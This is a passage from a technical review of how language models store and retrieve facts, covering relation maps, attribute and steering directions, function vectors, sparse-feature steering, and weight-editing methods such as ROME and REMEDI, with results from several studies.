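The scores are averages over relations and over five random splits of the data into training and test halves. On Llama 2, attribute directions beat the support vector machine at both classification and editing in every split. On GPT-J, when Chanin and colleagues counted all test prompts equally, attribute directions classified significantly better in one split, significantly worse in another, and about the same in the other three. But their edit success was higher in all five splits, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Two sets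 of directions can therefore recognise attributes about equally well but differ considerably in how well they change them.

The comparison may understate how well averaging works. Chanin and colleagues report one strength α per model rather than one per method, and the size of an edit also depends on the angle between the old and new directions. The averaged states of French and German cities share whatever is common to city names, so they may point in similar directions. If their cosine similarity were 0.9 (1 means identical), their difference would have length 0.45, compared with 1.41 if they were perpendicular. The edit would then be less than a third as large, and a low score would partly reflect its small size.

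### Why the figures don't match those for inverse edits

The 0.84 for GPT-J and the 81% that Hernandez and colleagues reported for inverse edits were measured with different success criteria. An attribute edit succeeds if the new object becomes more likely than the old one, while an inverse edit had to make the new object the top prediction. If GPT-J gives "Germany" a probability of 3%, "France" 2% and "the" 40% after an edit from France to Germany, the edit succeeds only by the first criterion. An attribute edit also subtracts the old direction, so it can succeed largely by lowering the probability of "France".

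Editing every layer also makes the task easier, because it removes much of the leakage that limited single-state edits. Chanin and colleagues also tested a different set of relations. They left out one-to-one relations such as countries and their capitals, because a direction for "Paris" as a capital would have no second country to be tested on. They were at a disadvantage in using the same layers and rank for every relation, whereas Hernandez and colleagues picked the best for each.

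### What the directions depend on

Truncating the inverse matters a great deal, as it does with inverse edits. Both scores on Llama 2 peaked at a rank of about 200 out of 4,096, which discards more than 95% of the map's directions.

Stopping the map at an earlier object layer helped classification but not editing. In the table, the final-layer version is 7 points less accurate on Llama 2 but has the same edit success, and its edit success on GPT-J is slightly higher. That version also uses only the first token of the object, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of using one token. A sweep over object layers on Llama 2 does separate them, and it shows that earlier layers improve accuracy most for objects with several tokens.

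De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, which adapts the derivative method to models that answer questions about images. They point out that by the last layer, inputs leading to the same next word have almost identical states, which makes the derivatives noisy. In Qwen3-VL-4B, stopping one layer earlier raised the method's accuracy on colours, materials, shapes and activities from 62% to 76%.

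In tests on Llama 2 with a single training example per map, Chanin and colleagues found that attribute directions worked better when the example had a different object from the target. For the direction "located in France", that would mean estimating the map from a city outside France. Edit success was 0.70 with a different object and 0.31 with the same one, while accuracy was 0.69 and 0.31. They don't know why, but suspect that examples with other objects have a regularising effect.

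The formulas suggest a more specific explanation. With a single example subject s₁, the offset is b = F(s₁) − Ws₁, so

W†(o − b) = W†(o − F(s₁)) + W†Ws₁

The first term contrasts the target's object state with the example's. If both objects are France, this term is close to zero, leaving the example city's own state, restricted to the directions that the truncated inverse keeps. That state can include much that is particular to the city. If the example is a Chinese city, the first term contrasts France with China, which is the kind of difference needed for an edit.

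Classification and editing also worked best at different subject layers. When Chanin and colleagues varied the subject layer from 10 to 21 on Llama 2, edit success was highest for directions from the earlier layers, while classification accuracy rose until layer 19. GPT-J showed the same pattern. Accuracy is low in early layers because the subject state holds few facts there. Leakage does not easily explain the decline in edit success, since the edit covers every layer regardless of where the direction comes from. Perhaps an early direction fits the early layers better, and changes there can affect more of the model's remaining computation.

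Some kinds of steering (changing a model's output by adding vectors to its hidden states) work better at late layers than at early ones. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering worked only at late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model. It had no effect at layers where concepts were present but not yet aligned with the output decoder.

Attribute directions need at least one training example for every object. De Senneville and colleagues avoid this by starting from the output decoder's row for the target word and using the transpose of the Jacobian instead of its inverse, which avoids dividing by small singular values. Their edits could also produce answers absent from the training examples, but less reliably. They produced new colours 25% of the time, compared with 84% for colours in the examples.

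### Directions that detect and directions that change

A direction can be good for detection and poor for editing because a detector benefits from any difference that is consistent, however small. Suppose subject states have just two independent coordinates. On average, German and French cities differ by 1 on the first coordinate and by 0.1 on the second, and the variance within each country is 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. A standard detector, the Fisher discriminant, divides each difference by the variance:

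(1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10)

The detector points almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the two countries barely differ. Adding it to the state of a French city would mostly move the state along that coordinate, far beyond the states of any German cities. The full inverse of a relation map has a similar problem because it divides by small singular values, rather than small variances.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a detector of this kind and the difference between the two class averages. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of averages than the best directions for detection in 59 of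 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The best detector of truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages, while the best detector of sentiment steered about as well.

This seems to contradict the results on Llama 2 and GPT-J, where averaging produced the worst edits. Equalising the side effects removes the problem of unequal pushes, which may explain part of the disagreement. The classifiers and tasks also differed. The experiments with images also found no consistent ranking between the two methods. With 16 training images per concept, averages steered better than a trained classifier for object names (21% against 10%) but worse for colours (20% against 26%).

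The gap is clearer in those experiments for object names in Qwen3-VL-4B. The trained classifier was right 87% of the time and the derivative-based direction 79%. When de Senneville and colleagues used the same directions to change the model's answer, the classifier's direction succeeded 10% of the time and the derivative-based direction 44%. After they increased the classifier's training set to 256 images per concept, its success rate fell to 5%.

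High accuracy also doesn't single out one direction. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Two directions built in different ways both separated the real from the invented almost perfectly, yet they were nearly perpendicular to each other and to a third direction that makes the model refuse to answer. Adding one of the two detecting directions made the model fabricate more. The study is small, with 100 questions in its main set, and the angles did not predict which behaviours could be steered. But it shows that a perfect detector may be one of many, most of which could be useless for editing.

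Adding a direction that detects a concept can even suppress that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, examined the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They found such directions for concepts including wealth-seeking and truthfulness. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen ranked an example of the concept above a non-example 97% of the time, yet suppressed wealth-seeking when added. Torop and colleagues searched for these cases, so the examples don't show how common they are, but the reversals seem to matter in practice. A standard method steers many heads at once, giving each direction the sign that detects the concept. Flipping the sign for heads that appeared inverted, judging by their effect on later heads, improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments.

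Trained classifiers are better at steering when they are restricted to directions that affect the model's output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used Jacobians to find those directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the total. Restricting classifiers to the 128 most influential directions raised median steering scores by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%.

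The low-rank inverse imposes a similar restriction. This may be why attribute directions edited GPT-J better than the support vector machine did, even though they were no better at classifying.

Shafran and Geva's findings also suggest a limit on reusing a direction. The direction that best promoted a concept varied with the surrounding text, and one taken from another text was at most 40% as well aligned with the concept as the best local direction. They used open-ended text, whereas an attribute direction only has to work in prompts about one relation. That narrower task may be why a single "located in Germany" vector can work for many cities.

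## Redirecting the model to another relation with inserted vectors

Inserting a relation vector at the final position keeps the subject the same but changes the question the model answers about it, whereas inverse edits and attribute directions change the answer to a fixed question.

Researchers have taken such vectors from feedforward outputs, whole hidden states and attention heads. Some seem to carry out the step from subject to object themselves, while others only select a step that later layers carry out.

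### A capital-city vector in a meaningless prompt

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, one worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. (This project came before the study of training data by Merullo, Smith and colleagues.) They decoded the state at the final position after each layer, as though that layer were the last. After layer 18 the top word was "Poland", and after layer 19 it was "Warsaw". The feedforward update at layer 19 made the difference:

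state for "Warsaw" = state for "Poland" + v

If v encodes the relation and nothing about Poland, it should work for other countries too. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that repeat three random words and a country, with no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". GPT-2 Medium normally continues the pattern with "China". They replaced the outputs of the last six feedforward layers with v and checked how highly the model ranked "Beijing". They also tested a vector for capitalising a word and one for putting a verb in the past tense, each taken from a single prompt.

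The right word reached first place for 21.3% of capitals, 53.5% of capitalised words and 7.8% of past tenses. Average ranks also improved, from about 10th place to 3rd for national capitals, from 17th to 4th for the capitals of US states, and from 7th to 3rd for past tenses. Irregular verbs improved about as much as regular ones.

These averages use the reciprocal of the rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), which weights successes heavily. National capitals averaged about 1/3, with 21.3% in first place, so the remaining capitals averaged only 6th or 7th. The past tenses that missed first place averaged between 3rd and 4th, so many of them were near misses.

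The most common failure was that the vector had no real effect, which happened for about 37% of countries, 20% of US states, 19% of verbs and 4% of capitalised words. The country's own name usually remained the top prediction, though sometimes the wrong city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals, especially for countries that rarely appeared in its training text. Tokenisation caused other errors. The word "purple" is one token, but "Purple" splits into "Pur" and "ple", and it is not obvious how a vector that capitalises whole words would produce "Pur".

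Replacing a single feedforward layer raised the right word's rank, but not to first place. Replacing any one of the late layers gave about the same gain, which suggests that the model normally spreads the update over several layers.

The vector also helped with ordinary questions. When asked for a capital without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium tends to begin a full sentence with "The". With the capital vector inserted, the model answered directly with the capital on 33.0% of prompts, up from 5.6%. These prompts already name the relation, so the vector mostly changes the form of the answer.

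How far the method generalises is uncertain. In GPT-J, capitalisation worked well but capitals and past tenses gave weaker results, possibly because the researchers had chosen the layers by hand for GPT-2 Medium. They also examined six more relations and concluded that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations, in which every subject has its own object. When the model converted "able" to "unable", the subject again appeared in the decoded predictions before the answer. It didn't for a country's language, a person's nationality or an animal's category. Noun plurals mostly didn't show the pattern either, although they are one-to-one. The researchers studied these six relations by decoding predictions, not by inserting vectors, so the results don't show that an inserted vector would fail.

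### Transplanting a relation from another prompt

Inserting whole hidden states can redirect a model for a wider range of relations. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, first looked for states that carry the relation without the subject. They gave Mistral-7B-instruct prompts such as "Given banana, the color of this food is" and added noise to the vectors for either the subject or the relation, which lowered the probability of the right answer. Then they restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones raised that probability again.

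At the final position, restoring a state from layers 0 to 3 had no effect. Restoring one from layers 4 to 15 repaired damage to the relation but not to the subject, and restoring one from layer 16 onward repaired both. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had the same three stages, with the relation-only stage starting at layer 9.

If the middle states carry only the relation, they should work with a new subject. Suppose that a donor prompt asks for the capital of France and a receiving prompt asks for the currency of Germany. Wang and colleagues copied the donor's states at the final position, from the first layer up to a chosen layer, into the run on the receiving prompt. The answer "Berlin" would mean that only the relation had moved, whereas "Paris" would mean that France had moved with it. For country capitals the results were:

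| Deepest layer copied | Capital of the new subject | Capital of the donor's subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 8 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 9 to 17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18 to 32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

The nine other reported relations behaved the same way. When the deepest copied layer was between 9 and 17, the model gave the new subject's answer 82% to 91% of the time. When it was layer 18 or later, the model gave the donor's answer 87% to 98% of the time. These relations include an athlete's sport and a person's religion, where many subjects share an object, so the one-to-one restriction doesn't apply here.

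No token follows the final position, so only the deepest copied state affects the next word. That state replaces everything the receiving run had computed there, including anything about Germany, so the later layers must get "Berlin" by attending to the earlier positions, where Germany's states are intact. A state copied from the middle layers determines which attribute they extract.

Wang and colleagues then removed the relation from the receiving prompt, leaving only "Given Germany," and inserted a relation state. For most relations, the model was about as accurate as with the full question. The exceptions included constellations and chief executives, which also gave poor results with inverse edits.

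In their relation-rewriting test, the researchers asked the model an ordinary question, such as "What is the currency of Germany?", while inserting a state for another relation. For each target relation, they paired ten subjects with 100 relations, including some that make no sense, such as the taste of Germany. When they inserted the state for the capital relation, the model gave the capital 86.5% of the time. Across the 11 relations with reported results, success ranged from 71.5% for a superhero's real name to 91.8% for an athlete's sport. Scaling the inserted state by 1.5 or 2 changed these rates by at most 2.3 percentage points.

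For comparison, the researchers left the states unchanged and added a correction to the question, such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city." This produced the capital only 15.8% of the time and did even worse for the other relations. But the prompt still contained the original question, which called for a different answer. Asking only for the capital would have worked much better, since they kept only facts that the model recalls correctly when asked.

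The three stages don't appear in every case. For past tenses and comparatives, the subject affected the final position before the relation did. When the prompt named the relation before the subject, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation still affected the final position first, but by a smaller margin.

### The delay between relation and subject

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the delay in four newer models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that name the subject last, such as "The capital of France is". Agarwal replaced the state at the final position with one from another prompt, the donor, testing every second layer. If the donor was about the language of France, the answer "French" meant that the relation had transferred. If it was about the capital of Japan, "Tokyo" meant that the subject had transferred. The onset of each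 effect was the first layer where it exceeded 40% and remained above 40% at the next tested layer.

| Model | Onset of relation transfer | Onset of subject transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 10 | layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | layer 16 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The gap is 31% to 44% of each model's depth. Raising the threshold to 50% narrows it to between 4 and 10 layers, but the relation still comes first in every model.

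A donor state about the language of France might produce "French" because it already contains the answer. To rule this out, Agarwal also used donors with a different subject. If the donor is about the language of Japan and the receiving prompt is about the capital of France, the model would output "Japanese" if it copied the donor's answer and "French" if it applied the donor's relation to France. At each model's best layer, the answer for the receiving prompt's subject appeared 79% to 86% of the time, and the donor's own answer at most 11%. This supports the transplantation results from Mistral. Agarwal's prompts also included past tenses and comparatives, but the published rates are averages over several relations, so some relations could be exceptions like those that Wang and colleagues found.

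Information about the subject was available long before it affected the final position. In early layers, replacing the state at the subject's token changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while replacing the state at the final position changed it only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed, with success rates of 2% to 4% at the subject and 88% to 97% at the final position.

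Edits to the subject state therefore have to be made in early layers, whereas a relation vector still works when inserted in the middle layers. Agarwal found the same pattern when adding directions, which are average differences between states, instead of replacing whole states. In the middle layers, adding relation directions succeeded 62% to 77% of the time, while adding subject directions succeeded only 1% to 25% of the time.

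### Relations shown by example

A prompt can also convey a relation through examples alone, as in "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted a vector for the relation from such prompts. They looked for it in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, because the heads move information between tokens.

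They first recorded each head's average output at the final position over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent relation, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If the right answer became more likely, that head had carried useful information about the task. In GPT-J they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

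v = sum over the selected heads of (average output on the task)

Adding the function vector v to the final position about a third of the way through GPT-J, in a prompt containing only a new word, raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures count only items the model gets right when given ten examples. Adding the average of the whole hidden state at that layer gave 9.5%, so building v from selected attention heads made a large difference. In Llama 2 70B, function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

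The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a sentence about what comes to mind when you think of the Netherlands, GPT-J continued with "Amsterdam" instead of tulips and windmills when the country-to-capital vector was inserted. But the vectors may not work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that its function vectors did not get Gemma 3 models to perform tasks when the prompt contained no examples.

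### Performing a mapping or selecting one

These successes seem to conflict with a result from the study that introduced relation maps. Hernandez and colleagues tested a simpler approximation that adds the same vector to every subject state:

o ≈ s + b

Here b is the average difference between object and subject states. This constant offset reproduced GPT-J's answers poorly compared with the full map, βWs + b. If adding a vector can't turn subject states into object states, we need another explanation for why inserting one changes the relation.

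Simple algebra shows why a constant offset has trouble with some relations. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, but adding b to their states leaves the difference between them unchanged. A matrix W can shrink that difference, so that both states end up near "trumpet". Antonyms are worse. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then adding it twice would have to return the original state:

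hot + v + v = hot

This is possible only if v is zero.

But this argument applies only to a vector that performs the whole mapping. An inserted vector can instead select a mapping that the rest of the model performs. Write x for the state at the final position, s for the subject state, and G for the computation in the remaining layers. The two possibilities are

performing: answer = decode(x + v)

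selecting: answer = decode(G(x + v, s))

In the first case, x must already represent the subject, and v must supply the whole change from subject to object. In the second case, G can be as nonlinear as the model allows, and it can read the subject from the subject's own position. The offset in the test by Hernandez and colleagues had to replace all the layers between the subject state and the output, so its failure isn't evidence that vectors can't select a mapping.

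The transplanted states belong to the second case. A state from a prompt about France can't contain the change from Germany to Berlin, since the later layers had to find Berlin. Function vectors mostly belong there too. In GPT-J, the antonym vector gave the right answer for 48.2% of words. A constant offset between words couldn't consistently map a word to its antonym and back. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, where a vector that performed the mapping by itself should still work as long as the state represented the subject.

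A function vector might still work partly by making a whole class of answers more likely. When Todd and colleagues decoded the capital vector, its top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then constructed new vectors that matched only the original vectors' 100 most likely words. The new vector for capitals produced the right answer 58.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the original. The one for antonyms was right only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2%. Promoting likely words may therefore explain much of the capital vector's effect, but it explains almost none of the antonym vector's effect.

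The feedforward vectors from GPT-2 Medium are the best candidates for performing a mapping. Merullo and colleagues inserted them late, after the country's name had become the top prediction, and in place of the feedforward outputs that would normally supply the change. Adding the capitalisation vector capitalised a word and subtracting it did the reverse, as simple arithmetic would predict. However, attention still ran in those layers and could have brought in information from "China" earlier in the prompt. The experiment doesn't separate any such contribution from the vector's.

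Whether offsets can perform a mapping also depends on which part of the state they act on. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested word analogies in Llama 2 7B. They took the state for "Athens", subtracted "Greece", added "China", and checked whether the result was closer to "Beijing" than to any other word in the task. With raw hidden states, this worked 47% of the time. They suspected that other information in the states, such as spelling, interfered.

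To filter it out, Feucht and colleagues used attention heads that copy the meaning of a word rather than its exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) had found that transferring these heads' outputs between translation prompts changes the concept in the answer but not its language. Each head applies a fixed matrix to the states it reads, and they summed the matrices of 80 heads to get one matrix, L. Multiplying every state by L before doing the arithmetic raised accuracy to 80%. Accuracy stayed high when they kept only 256 of L's 4,096 directions, so the useful information occupies a small part of the state.

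After this filtering, the analogy has the form

L(Beijing) ≈ L(China) + L(Athens − Greece)

The right-hand side is a matrix times the subject's state plus a constant, the same form as a relation map. Here, though, one matrix serves many relations, and the constant determines which relation applies. The hybrid maps of Rohweder and colleagues divide in a similar way, with the shared part determining whether the answer was a capital or a largest city. A constant offset can therefore work well once a suitable matrix has removed irrelevant differences between states.

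The filtered arithmetic still failed for opposites, as the algebra predicts, and for many relations in which subjects share objects. It also tested only geometry, because Feucht and colleagues compared vectors without inserting any into the model. On their project page, they speculate that the feedforward vectors in GPT-2 Medium may be the same offsets, acting on the output of the meaning-copying heads. Testing this would require inserting an offset calculated from word analogies and comparing its effect with that of a feedforward vector from the same model.

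Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, studied how training could produce this kind of arithmetic. They analysed a small transformer with nonlinear attention, trained on artificial questions and answers, and proved that it learns to retrieve a task vector from the examples in a prompt and add it to the state for the last word. When trained only on pairs of words and answers, without question-like sentences, it memorised irrelevant details instead. In their artificial data, though, each answer's vector already equals the question word's vector plus a multiple of the task vector, apart from noise and unrelated meanings. The proof therefore explains how a model could find and use this structure, but not where it comes from. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to factual recall with one-token answers.

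### Steering with groups of sparse features

Each vector described above combines everything that a layer or a set of heads contributes. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked with smaller pieces, the features of sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Gemma 2 2B, the set has 16,384 features per layer, and many respond to a recognisable topic.

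For each prompt, they took the most active features at every token and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together across the prompt. Discarding features that are active in all sorts of text left separate groups of linked features. Some groups corresponded to a subject, such as China, and others to a relation, such as the language of a country. To change the relation, they set the features in the old relation's group to zero and increased those in the new relation's group.

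Inserting vectors to redirect the model to another relation worked 93% of the time for facts about countries and 98% of the time for translating words into Spanish, French or German. For example, this could make the model name the capital of China when asked for the country's language. Changing the subject and the relation together worked 90% of the time for countries and 64% for translation.

For verbs, steering succeeded only 23% of the time on average, and the rate varied widely between relations. It was 81% for a verb's first letter and 31% for its capitalised form, but zero for synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. Deng and colleagues suggest that groups of features work when a relation consistently promotes one kind of word, such as currencies or German words. Almost any verb could be the antonym of some other verb, so the antonym relation has no one kind of word to promote. They think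 attention heads may handle such relations better, which fits the partial success of function vectors on antonyms.

The feature groups did better than single features. When the researchers used only the most influential feature for each country relation, success fell from 93% to 83%. The test sets were small, with 10 countries, 11 words for translation and 8 verbs. The researchers also chose the groups partly by hand, after seeing what removing them did. Success rates may be lower for relations where nobody has selected groups this way.

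Groups for subjects usually began in the first layer, while most relation groups lay in the last quarter to half of the model. These relation groups are later than the layers where transplanted relation states begin to work, but the findings are compatible, since Agarwal's relation directions still succeeded 41% to 76% of the time in late layers. In the translation and verb tasks, removing a relation group without adding another tended to make the model repeat the word in the question. Similarly, GPT-2 Medium's top prediction was "Poland" at an intermediate stage, before the update for capitals.

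### When the prompt supplies the facts

All of these relations depend on knowledge stored in the model's weights. The feedforward vectors seem to play little part when the model can answer from facts stated in the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues included the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" in the prompt, GPT-2 Medium's decoded predictions went to "Warsaw" without passing through "Poland". In the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, removing 24 feedforward layers lowered accuracy by 17% on a task whose answers could be copied from the prompt, and by 73% on a version that required the model to capitalise the copied word.

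Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied what takes the place of a relation vector in such prompts. The prompts list four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and then ask what one of the people eats. Let h be the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The change from asking about the first fact to asking about the second is

v = average of h(question about fact 2) − h(question about fact 1)

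Zhou averaged over prompts with various names and foods, then added v once to the question about Petra in a new prompt. If v encodes the position of a fact in the list, the model should answer "amaranth". Zhou counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right, which is stricter than the first-token scoring common in this field.

| Source of the inserted vector or state | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
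|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from other prompts about eating | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Vector from the same relation, average of six relations | 72% | 47% | 18% |
| Vector from a different relation, average of six relations | 70% | 46% | 16% |
| Whole state from another prompt about eating | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |

Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. A vector calculated from one of the six relations (which include owning an animal, visiting a city and playing a sport) worked nearly as well for the others. The vector therefore encodes the order in which the prompt mentions the facts, and the model gets their content from the prompt. In another test, one fact had two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple", so the order of the names no longer matched the order of the facts. Vectors chosen by the order of facts worked 65.3% of the time in Qwen, and vectors chosen by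 the order of names never did.

These vectors select a fact, which the later layers then read out, much as the transplanted relation states select an attribute. They also stop working at a similar stage. In Gemma, success fell from 44.3% at layer 22 to zero at layer 23. As Zhou replaced the whole state in later layers, the first word of the donor's own answer appeared more often, just as "Paris" replaced "Berlin" in the deeper transplants.

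One of Zhou's experiments changes the relation. The prompt states, in order, what Alice eats, what she carries, what Bob eats and what he carries, so a vector that changes the question from what Alice eats to what she carries also moves from the first fact to the second. Zhou then rearranged the facts. In Qwen, vectors calculated for the same changes of relation in the original order worked only 22.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for vectors chosen to match the new positions. In Gemma the rates were 5.5% and 19.9%. Llama almost never switched relations with either kind of vector, but even inserting its own state for the right question worked only 11.8% of the time, so its result is weak evidence. A state for "capital" can redirect a question about almost any country because the model already knows the capitals. Zhou found no vector for "carries" here that transferred as widely, because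 the change needed depended on where the prompt put the facts.

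## How these edits compare with weight editing and prompting

Supplying facts in the prompt, as in Zhou's experiments, is the simplest way to change a model's output about an entity. A user can write "Miles Davis plays the guitar" before the question, without access to hidden states. An engineer can instead change the model's weights so that every later prompt about Davis leads to "guitar". An inverse edit changes one hidden state during one run, without changing the prompt or the weights.

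### Writing a fact into the weights

The best-known weight-editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. It changes one matrix in one feedforward layer. Such a layer applies two matrices in turn. The first expands the hidden state into a longer vector of activations, and the second compresses the activations into the update that the layer adds to the state. ROME treats the second matrix, M, as a memory whose input is a key k and whose output is a value v:

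v = Mk

*SUIT* (2025) describes methods of this family as using a key that encodes the entity and a value that encodes the relation and the attribute. The key at "Davis" would identify the musician, and the value would include the fact that he plays the trumpet. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also applies ROME to Mamba, a non-transformer language model, on the grounds that any linear transformation can serve as a key-value memory.

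To make GPT-J answer "guitar", a researcher first picks the layer. The default in GPT-J is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a choice that rests on averaged results from a form of state replacement. ROME then puts various short texts xⱼ before the name, records the key at "Davis" each time, and averages:

k* = average of k(xⱼ + "Miles Davis")

Finding the value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector would lead to "guitar". ROME searches for one by gradient descent. It substitutes a trial vector z for the layer's output at "Davis" and adjusts z to minimise

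average of −log P("guitar" given xⱼ + "Miles Davis plays the") + D

The first term falls as "guitar" becomes more likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on a neutral prompt, such as "Miles Davis is a", move from the original ones. The best z becomes the new value v*.

So far the weights are unchanged. The last step writes the new pair into M with a closed-form update, which *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) gives as

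M′ = M + (v* − Mk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C records which directions are common among keys. The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. M′ changes the outputs for the sampled keys less than any other matrix that sends k* exactly to v*. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as preserving old facts while memorising a new one. It shows that MEMIT, a successor to ROME, replaces the exact match with a least-squares fit, which lets it write many facts at once.

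Multiplying M′ by k* confirms that the result is v*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v* − Mk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction is the share of the edit that reaches the other key. Suppose keys have two coordinates, with C = diag(9, 1) and k* = (1, 1). The key (1, 0), which lies along the common direction, receives a tenth of the edit instead of the half it would receive without C. But the key (0, 1), which lies along the rarer direction, receives nine-tenths. If Louis Armstrong's key resembles Miles Davis's along rare directions, the edit may also change the instrument the model gives for Armstrong.

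A weight edit affects every user and every prompt that produces a similar key, until someone reverses it. An inverse edit lasts for one run. A sentence in the prompt lasts as long as it stays in the context, and users can add one without access to the model's internals. *DynEdit* (2026) notes this advantage but also points out that the limited context length makes it hard to add many facts.

### Training an editor on descriptions

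*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, a method for editing a model's representations. Like an inverse edit, REMEDI changes the subject state temporarily, but it learns from examples what change to make. Hernandez and Andreas also worked on the study that introduced relation maps.

The user describes the desired attribute in words, such as "plays the oboe". GPT-J processes the description, and REMEDI averages the hidden states of its tokens to get an attribute vector a. The edited subject state is

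z = s + Ra + c

where training determines the matrix R and the offset c. In one illustration, z replaces the state at "John" in the prompt "John went to work at", and the intended continuation is "the concert hall". The description mentions no concert hall, so the model has to infer it from the oboe.

Ra + c is an affine function that maps the text of an attribute to a change in the subject state, but it is not an inverted relation map. Its matrix is trained only to make edits succeed, rather than computed from the model's derivatives, and one matrix covers many relations.

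Each training example contains a prompt about an entity, an attribute, and the continuation that should follow once the entity has that attribute. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_target + λ₁L_prior + λ₂L_KL

L_target is −log P(new continuation) and L_prior is log P(old continuation), so minimizing them makes the new continuation more likely and the old one less likely. L_KL is the total shift in the model's predictions at the tokens between the name and the answer. Without L_KL, an editor could lower the other two terms by making GPT-J output "tennis" at every position after an athlete's name. To edit known facts, the researchers set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10 and trained on 5,000 examples.

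Unlike an attribute direction, which adds the same change to every subject, REMEDI can add a change that varies from one subject to another. This is because it usually computes the vector a from a full sentence that includes the subject's name, and attention can carry information about the subject to the words that describe the attribute.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark to test ROME. Each item pairs a fact with a false replacement, for example that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. Hernandez, Li and Andreas compared several methods on 5,000 items held out of REMEDI's training. The prompting method put the new fact in a sentence before the question. They also tried replacing the entity's name with the name of another entity that really has the new attribute. For example, they replaced the Versace headquarters with Harrods when the new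 location was London.

Four of the measures matter most here:

- Efficacy is the share of prompts for which the new object is more likely than the old one.
- Neighbourhood is the share of predictions about similar entities that stay the same.
- Consistency compares the model's text about the edited entity with Wikipedia articles about entities that really have the new attribute. The comparison counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.
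- Essence makes the same kind of comparison between the model's descriptions of the entity before and after the edit.

| Method on GPT-J | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | 80.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| Swapped name | 79.9 | 100 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |

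The temporary methods score 100 on neighbourhood because they edit only the chosen entity, so a prompt about a different athlete runs on the original GPT-J. This is a practical advantage over ROME, which changed about 21% of the predictions about similar entities, but it doesn't show that REMEDI's edits are precise. A harder test would mention both athletes in one prompt, so that attention could carry the edit from one to the other.

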